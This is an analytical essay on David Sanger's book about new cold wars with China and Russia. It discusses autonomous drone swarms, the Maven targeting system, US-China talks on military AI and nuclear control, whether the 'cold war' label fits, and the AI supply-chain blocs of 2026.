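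### Schmidt's swarms

In the summer of 2023, high school students in a run-down factory near Kyiv were soldering Chinese components into drones that cost about $350 each. Soldiers strapped a kilogram of explosive to each one and flew it into a target. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, admired this inventiveness but feared it wouldn't be enough, because Russia had more people and was willing to lose them, oil prices were high, and China was selling parts to both sides.

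He began funding cheap autonomous drones that would attack in swarms. They would keep communicating with each other after losing contact with their operators, learn to evade air defences, and reorganise when the enemy shot some of them down. Sanger doubts that a military used to $10 million drones can easily switch to disposable ones.

The case for autonomy is largely that an autonomous drone can carry on when the enemy jams its communications, while one that needs a pilot fails. But a drone that has lost contact also can't get human approval to fire. Schmidt concedes that "there's an awful lot of moral issues here". The Pentagon promises "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Manson told Hendrix that this wording implies something closer to supervision than the "human in the loop" that military leaders often promise.

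Schmidt now openly expects humans to supervise weapons without necessarily approving each shot. In Gardels's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, an interview from the war's fifth year, he says humans will be "on the loop", able to intervene, and compares this to ordinary delegation down a chain of command. The comparison is weak, because a soldier can refuse an unlawful order or stand trial for obeying one.

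Schmidt makes a better argument about precision, that a cheap drone flying through one window does far less harm than artillery flattening a city block. That is true of a single strike, but cheap strikes also make it easier to attack more often. Schmidt has founded companies that make military drones, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. Manson points to another way around jamming, a fibre-optic cable that trails behind the drone and keeps the pilot in control. Nobody she interviewed had foreseen it.

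### Maven since 2024

Maven has grown a great deal since the book came out. Manson reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from her book, that every branch of the US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, which draws on more than 150 data feeds. NATO began using a version in spring 2025. The Pentagon awarded Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion a year later. Kraus reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control.

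Google has also returned to military work, and in 2025 it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, found that staff seemed to have little leverage over the company's new Pentagon contract. The AI company Anthropic has since fought the Pentagon over limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, while other companies, including Google, were more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms.

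An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that image recognition had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had raised it to 5,000. The 2026 war with Iran was the first chance to see anything near that scale. US Central Command said it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 12,000 by early April. It also said AI had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds. Manson identified the tools as the Maven Smart System and Anthropic's model Claude.

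The first day's total was a fifth of the supposed capacity, and Manson cautions that AI is not necessarily the reason for the pace. She also said in April that the United States had not yet achieved its stated aims in Iran, despite all the targets it had struck. Sanger had found the same problem in Ukraine, where being able to see the enemy was not enough to win the war.

Ukraine has largely overcome one of the limits he described in 2024, but with its own software. Its Delta system began as a digital map and now serves most of the military, from frontline soldiers to top commanders, according to Bienvenue and colleagues. The other limits remain in some form:

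- **Jamming** is still a major reason to pursue autonomy. The Pentagon's Replicator programme tried to put Maven's algorithms on cheap drones that could defend Taiwan, but Manson says this didn't go very well. Spray on a camera lens could make the software lose track of a ship.
- **Quantity** still counts. Schmidt told Gardels that Russia aims to build 1,000 Shahed attack drones a day, while Lockheed Martin made 600 Patriot interceptors in a year.
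- **Reliability** is still a problem for Manson, who calls AI "a narrow, faulty tool".

The human role has shrunk. The people developing the Maven Smart System described to Manson a decision cycle with humans at six points. Computers were replacing them at three, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor. Commanders still made the final decision to strike, but one officer described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession, "Accept. Accept. Accept.", a pace that makes human approval of targets only a formality.

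### Keeping AI away from nuclear weapons

In the published extract, Sanger treats AI mainly as a military asset. He presents it as part of the technological lead that keeps the United States ahead of Russia and China, and the dangers he raises are about how people use it to kill. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the powers also compete over AI commercially, as they do over chips and electric batteries. He does not mention in the extract that AI might act against its owners' wishes, but the extract is one edited passage from a twenty-chapter book.

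Sanger comes closest to treating AI as a hazard in itself when he discusses nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024. Days later, he told the Council that the talks gave the two countries a chance to commit to keeping AI "a million miles away" from nuclear command and control. He could not imagine having that conversation with Russia.

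The Geneva meeting went poorly. The Americans wanted to discuss misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese wanted to discuss export controls, according to NewsTimes' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026). Officials had called it the first of several meetings, but no more followed under Biden. But in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks for that agreement.

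The agreement covers much less than Sanger had in mind. It establishes who decides to launch, but leaves both countries free to use AI in the warning and intelligence systems that inform the decision. Schmidt, who went to Beijing with Henry Kissinger in 2023 to urge Xi toward a deal on the subject, thinks the danger lies in those systems. He fears that a machine working exactly as designed could act on bad data faster than anyone can stop it. He also warns that if AI gets better at finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers, a country may doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike.

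CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that Trump and Xi barely discussed AI when they met in South Korea in October 2025. They revived the idea of an AI dialogue after their summit in May 2026. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised limiting it to modest technical exchanges and leaving out export controls. That would at least avoid the argument over export controls that dominated the Geneva talks.

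In September the US and China agreed to hold AI talks in November and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The plan for an incident channel implies that AI can cause trouble neither government intended, which is a more direct recognition of AI as a hazard than anything in Sanger's extract. Neither side appears to have announced that the November talks took place.

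Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it both as an agreement that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and as one that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

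The first version would rule out Schmidt's swarms once they lost contact with their operators. The second would probably allow them, since one drone attacking one vehicle is hardly a major action. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

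## Is "cold war" the right name for this rivalry?

Sanger and Brooks weren't sure about the name when they began. Sanger told the Wilson Center that they had constantly debated whether this was a new cold war and which parts of it resembled the old one. They concluded that the United States is "fully in one", as Sanger put it, but that it looks very little like the one older Americans remember.

### The case for the plural

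In the old Cold War, the United States had one main adversary, and Sanger describes the contest as overwhelmingly military. The two societies barely traded, and he jokes that Americans bought only caviar and vodka from the Soviets. Today the United States faces two nuclear-armed rivals and depends on one of them, China, for many goods. Sanger leaves out the grain that Moscow bought from American farmers in the 1970s, but the contrast in trade is sound.

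Sanger gave another reason for the plural in *'New Cold Wars' examines America's struggles with China and Russia*, his PBS interview with Schifrin and Dodd. "The S in the title is important", he said, because Russia and China now operate together, which "never happened in the old Cold War". That is wrong, because Moscow and Beijing signed an alliance in 1950 and backed the same side in Korea before falling out around 1960. Sanger knows this history, since he told GZERO Media that the Soviets were "top dog" when they arrived in China in the 1950s and that the roles have since reversed.

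How close China and Russia are today is also open to doubt. Colin Kahl, then the third-ranking official at the Pentagon, told reporters during Biden's second year that the partnership was real. Sanger asked Biden about it the next day, and Biden answered that the two countries couldn't get along. Ian Bremmer pointed out to Sanger that China had been slow to commit to a gas pipeline that Russia badly needs. Sanger conceded that he didn't see much coordination. He thinks China wants to lead a working international system by 2049, while Russia has no hope of leading one and can only disrupt.

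That difference is a better argument for the plural than the partnership is, because a policy that suits one rival may not suit the other. But Sanger counts more than two cold wars. Robertson (2024), in *Backstory for a World in Turmoil*, quotes him as saying that "instead of one cold war there are now several with different dimensions", including those with Iran and North Korea. Used that broadly, the term means little more than hostility. While researching the book, Brooks found an even looser use in an old transcript, in which George W. Bush called the fight against al-Qaeda the new Cold War.

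### Containment without the name

Biden rejected the label from his first speech to the United Nations onward. But in that speech he said he was not seeking a cold war, which could be true even if one had already begun. Robertson also quotes him speaking of a "battle between autocracies and democracies", which is very close to Cold War language.

Sanger replies that cutting off a rival's technology is containment, whatever a president calls it, and he thinks it "certainly feels like" a cold war in Beijing. His argument is sound but incomplete. Walter Clemens, reviewing the book for the think tank CEPA, notes that the original containment aimed to prevent other countries from becoming communist. Washington did restrict technology to the Soviet bloc, but as one part of a much larger policy, and Sanger has shown only that this part has returned.

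Brooks said that in calling the rivalry a cold war, she and Sanger were not suggesting that anyone who took the old one as a model "will have any luck". The old Cold War ended with an American victory and the collapse of the adversary, and she doubts that anyone looking at China, Russia and the United States today could predict such an ending. Kimmage's review for CSIS gives a reason for this doubt. He thinks that if the United States "won" the Cold War, it did so through technology, by surging ahead in computers and microchips from the 1970s. The United States won't have such an easy advantage over China, which has invested massively in science and sometimes outpaces it.

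Sanger and Brooks also differ over how much of the old period is worth reviving. Sanger misses the detailed arguments about nuclear strategy in the Kennedy–Nixon debates and wants the public to engage with such questions again. Brooks replied that there was also "a lot of outright lying" to Americans at the time, and that one narrative dominated. She isn't sure the last fifty years are a good model.

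Much of the dispute comes from using "cold war" in two senses. As a common noun, it means any long contest short of direct war, which describes America's rivalries with both China and Russia. Most reviewers object to the comparison with the American–Soviet contest that the proper noun implies.

### Where the comparison fails

Latham and Leybold (2024), in *Review*, written for the website E-International Relations, argue that rigid ideological blocs have given way to fluid, pragmatic relationships. They say China and Russia cooperate to counter Western dominance, not because they share an ideology, and that their ties with Iran and North Korea are just as practical. Sanger and Brooks would accept most of this. Sanger calls the China-Russia partnership uneasy, and Brooks described India as a hedging country and a "bellwether" of whether the world is separating into blocs.

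Latham and Leybold admit that Sanger sometimes makes these distinctions, but complain that he keeps falling back on the Cold War. They also make the old blocs sound firmer than they were, given that Yugoslavia broke with Moscow in 1948 and China did so about a decade later. Their point about ideology is harder to answer. The Soviet Union wanted other countries to adopt its creed, and neither Putin nor Xi has much of an equivalent.

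In *Restoring a broken global order* (2024), a New York Times review republished by Business Standard, an executive editor of *Foreign Affairs* thinks Sanger depicts something closer to earlier great-power rivalries, in which interests counted for more than ideology and the powers depended on each other. The book lends some support to this view. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Sanger that the war in Ukraine had looked at different times like a cyber war, a Second World War tank war and First World War trench warfare. Sanger concludes that the new era is "part 1914, part 1941 and part 2022", all dates outside the Cold War.

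The Cold War is still the best comparison when it comes to nuclear weapons. According to Sanger, American intelligence intercepted communications from a Russian general responsible for moving nuclear weapons in October 2022, amid talk of using one in Ukraine. Some officials thought the odds of Putin using one could reach fifty-fifty in certain circumstances. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, warned his Russian counterpart that the United States would respond by destroying "what is left of your military in Ukraine". Biden compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis. No government in 1914 had to consider the risk of nuclear war, and that risk probably explains better than anything else why Washington armed Ukraine but stayed out of the fighting.

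The new rivalry may be less stable than the original Cold War. John West, in his review for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, recalls that the two superpowers could count each other's weapons and talk over a hotline. Now there are more players and more chances to miscalculate. Sanger called the new era "more complex and dangerous", according to KQED's *Have We Entered Into a New Cold War Era?* (2024). He told GZERO that Washington must decide whether to plan for the Russian and Chinese nuclear forces separately or as a combined threat, and that the decision will determine whether it starts building nuclear weapons again.

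In The Dispatch, Mark Sawyer complains that the title is "reductionist" for such a nuanced book. He still finds the phrase "cold war" useful because it reminds readers that competition on this scale can absorb a country's money and attention. The end of the first Cold War freed funds for housing and education, and European governments now have to make the opposite choice. Brooks similarly worries that the countries that would have to lead on poverty or climate change are "busy fighting with each other about spy balloons". But the phrase can also be used to ask for more money, which weakens Sawyer's defence of it. Sanger comes close to using it this way when he argues for much larger spending on chip factories.

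Kimmage disputes the book's claim that "globalization is out" and that national self-reliance has replaced it (p. 411). He points out that China is pushing hard for its own style of globalisation, that Russia has kept its war going by finding new suppliers and markets abroad, and that Biden redirected American trade without ending it. Sanger could answer that he was describing what governments now want, but Kimmage's argument is stronger. The claim is hard to reconcile with Sanger's own case for the title, which rests on how much China and the United States still need each other.

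Kimmage also contrasts the proxy wars of the Cold War with today's wars of conquest. Russia is trying to take over Ukraine, and China might try to take Taiwan. He finds this distinction in the book, so it is an objection to the name more than to Sanger, who says only that the rivalry will remain a cold war "if we're lucky". But Kimmage goes too far when he says that direct conflict on the scale now threatened in Ukraine would have been unthinkable in the Cold War. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea, and the Cuban crisis came closer to war than anything since. For Washington, arming Ukraine against Russia also looks much like a proxy war.

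### What reviewers praised and missed

Most reviewers admired the book. James Stavridis, a retired admiral and former NATO commander who reviewed it for The Cipher Brief, called it an "outstanding work of contemporary history" and praised its access, sourcing and anecdotes. He does not object to the title. The reviewer for the New York Times, where Sanger works, found the book "cogent" and "revealing". West called it a "must-read", and the United States Studies Centre reviewer judged it "excellent and important". The Financial Times and NPR put it on their lists of the best books of 2024.

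Most complaints about the book's scope concern who is missing. Sawyer wanted more on Congress and public opinion, including the shrinking margins by which aid for Ukraine and Taiwan had passed since 2022. He notes that 57 percent of Americans still supported aid to Ukraine in the summer of 2024, but that this majority was declining. The United States Studies Centre reviewer thinks American allies are "too much bit-part players", although alliances are Washington's main advantage over its rivals. The Times reviewer wanted equally full portraits of Moscow and Beijing, but accepted that neither government would let in a reporter like Sanger. The same reviewer described the book as a mostly laudatory account of Biden's foreign policy, except on the war in Gaza.

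Sanger and Brooks did travel to India and Taiwan, and they also had lunch with Finland's president, who had spent years telling Finns to stay outside NATO and changed his mind after the 2022 invasion. But the complaints are somewhat relevant to the title, because world politics looks like a contest among three capitals when seen from the White House. A book with more of Delhi, Jakarta or even Congress in it might have made "cold war" seem a less natural name.

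### Two disagreements about the contents

Reviewers disagree about whether the book neglects technology. Latham and Leybold say Sanger underestimates economic and technological competition and emphasizes military and geopolitical contests. Kimmage lists new technology and its military uses as one of the book's three themes, and suspects Sanger wrote the book partly to warn readers about falling behind China. The United States Studies Centre reviewer names the TSMC material as one of two passages that stand out. Sawyer singles out a chapter in which Microsoft's security staff watch Russian cyberattacks begin hours before American officials can see tanks crossing the border.

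The book has so much on chips, AI and private companies that it's hard to say it neglects technology. But Latham and Leybold may be right about the balance, and Brooks unintentionally supports them. She told the Wilson Center that the Russian chapters came easily, while she and Sanger spent a long time working out how to make a chapter on China engaging. They "kept getting drawn into the Russia section", she said, because a war is vivid. The technological rivalry is mainly with China, so its coverage would have suffered most.

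The other disagreement is over whether Sanger tells Washington what to do. Sawyer calls the book "descriptive, not prescriptive". Kimmage agrees that it is "not a set of prescriptions", then ends his review by saying that Sanger charts the course for a successful foreign policy. Kirkus Reviews (2024) read it as a "provocative treatise" that calls for engagement and peaceful competition. Latham and Leybold found a whole list of recommendations:

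- drive a wedge between Russia and China
- renew NATO's strength
- invest in cybersecurity
- avoid needless provocations of China over tariffs and sanctions

Robertson adds hotlines, talks between militaries and, when the time is right, arms control, though it can be hard to tell his views from Sanger's because he moves so freely between them.

Sanger told the Wilson Center that the book argues, in its later pages, that Biden's return to industrial competition will work only if investment continues. This suggests that the book is a narrative history with some advice, most of it probably near the end. More important for the title, Latham and Leybold observe that Sanger's recommendations don't depend on a Cold War framework, so hotlines and secure chip supplies would be just as sensible if the rivalry were called something else.

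### The AI blocs of 2026

Events since publication have strengthened one part of the comparison. In 2025 Washington launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. About two dozen had joined by August 2026. In July 2026 Xi launched a rival, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which promotes China's freely downloadable models. The next month Reuters saw a draft State Department letter warning 35 partner countries that Washington would exclude them from its coalition if they also joined China's, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026).

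Stanciuc (2026) called this a loyalty test in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*. China's state-run Global Times called the US push a gamble that was doomed to fail, in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026). By October the State Department was saying publicly that countries could not be "trusted partners" while also working on a competing vision of AI.

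Many governments would rather work with both the United States and China. Kazakhstan joined the American group in June and became a founding member of the Chinese one about three weeks later. Chan and Tang (2026) report in *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* that Kazakhstan has a data-centre deal involving Nvidia worth up to $10 billion and attracted a record $2.8 billion of Chinese investment in 2025. "Everyone is hedging," a former Kazakh diplomat told them. Indonesia has joined China's organisation but also wants access to American technology, and Singapore is considering membership. The Saudi company Humain has built a platform on an open Chinese model, and Saudi Arabia is also buying advanced Nvidia chips.

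Brooks expected middle powers to behave this way. West found the same theme in the book, where much of the world insists that it doesn't want to choose. Hedging doesn't prove that "cold war" is the wrong name, since India and Egypt took help from both superpowers in the 1950s and 1960s. But a country can now combine the two sides' technology more easily, for example by running a Chinese model on American chips, whereas it could hardly have joined both NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Latham and Leybold are therefore right that alignments are fluid, though Washington is trying to make them less so.

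Countries that need American computing power will find that pressure hardest to resist. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Chan and Tang that Britain and Germany, which have no powerful frontier models of their own, may have to align with the United States to get chips and data centres. Vashistha (2026) objects in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how the two powers build, test and govern AI.

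Other critics, writing about the framing in general rather than Sanger's book, think the cold war story mainly serves the technology industry. Shahid Khan Naeem, in Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026), calls the story a convenient shield against efforts to rein in Silicon Valley. His opening example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024, after OpenAI fired him, that the race to superintelligence would "determine the future of the free world". Aschenbrenner then ran a $45 billion AI hedge fund until it collapsed in July 2026. Heidy Khlaaf similarly argues in the AI Now Institute's *Big Tech Enters the War Business* that by presenting themselves as defenders of the nation, companies can dismiss any call for accountability as harmful to national interests. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026) accuses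 the government and the industry of using fear of China to win over Americans who dislike the rapid construction of data centres.

Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, question whether the race is real. They compare the alarm over DeepSeek in January 2025, which Senator Chuck Schumer called a "wake-up call", with the alarm over Sputnik in 1957, and complain that people are too preoccupied with who is winning to ask basic questions. He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, also examine the framing. They reviewed the literature and concluded that it is largely driven by "securitisation", meaning that officials and policy experts treat AI as a matter of national security because it has military as well as civilian uses.

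These critics are right to ask who benefits, and the question applies to Sanger too, since executives and military contractors are among his important sources. But a story that suits companies can still be true. The rivalry has also cost some of them money, especially Nvidia, which lost much of its Chinese business to the export controls. Washington probably wouldn't have used cold war talk to justify those controls if such talk served only to protect the industry.

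Feffer (2026), in *The Dawn of a New Cold War*, keeps the name but gives the conflict a different cause. He thinks the tension between the United States and China is essentially a battle over resources, with American chips on one side and Chinese rare earths on the other. His account fits well with the bargaining since 2025, in which Trump eased chip restrictions while China eased its limits on minerals. It fits less well with the dispute over Taiwan, because Beijing claimed the island for decades before anyone made an advanced chip there.
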